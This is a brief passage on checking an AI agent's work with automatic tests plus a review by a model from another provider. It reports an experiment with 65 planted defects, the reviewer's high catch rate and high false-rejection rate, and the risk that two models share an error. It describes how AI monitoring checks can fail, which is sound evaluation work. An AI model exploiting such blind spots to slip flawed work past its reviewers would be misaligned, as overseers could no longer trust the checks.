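Combining automatic tests with a review by another model can catch nearly all planted defects, but it can also reject many correct changes. Zhou planted 65 defects in a library of analysis tools. The automatic tests missed 47 of them, and a reviewing model from a different provider then caught all but one of those. The same reviewer rejected 40 of 69 correct changes. That may be acceptable for new tools, which a programmer can revise and resubmit, but a checker who withdrew every claim the reviewer rejected would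 lose many sound results.

Having a model from a different company review the agent's work may reduce the risk that the author and the reviewer share a misconception, but it doesn't remove that risk. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, warns that an error would go unnoticed if the model that proposes a result and the model that checks it share the error.
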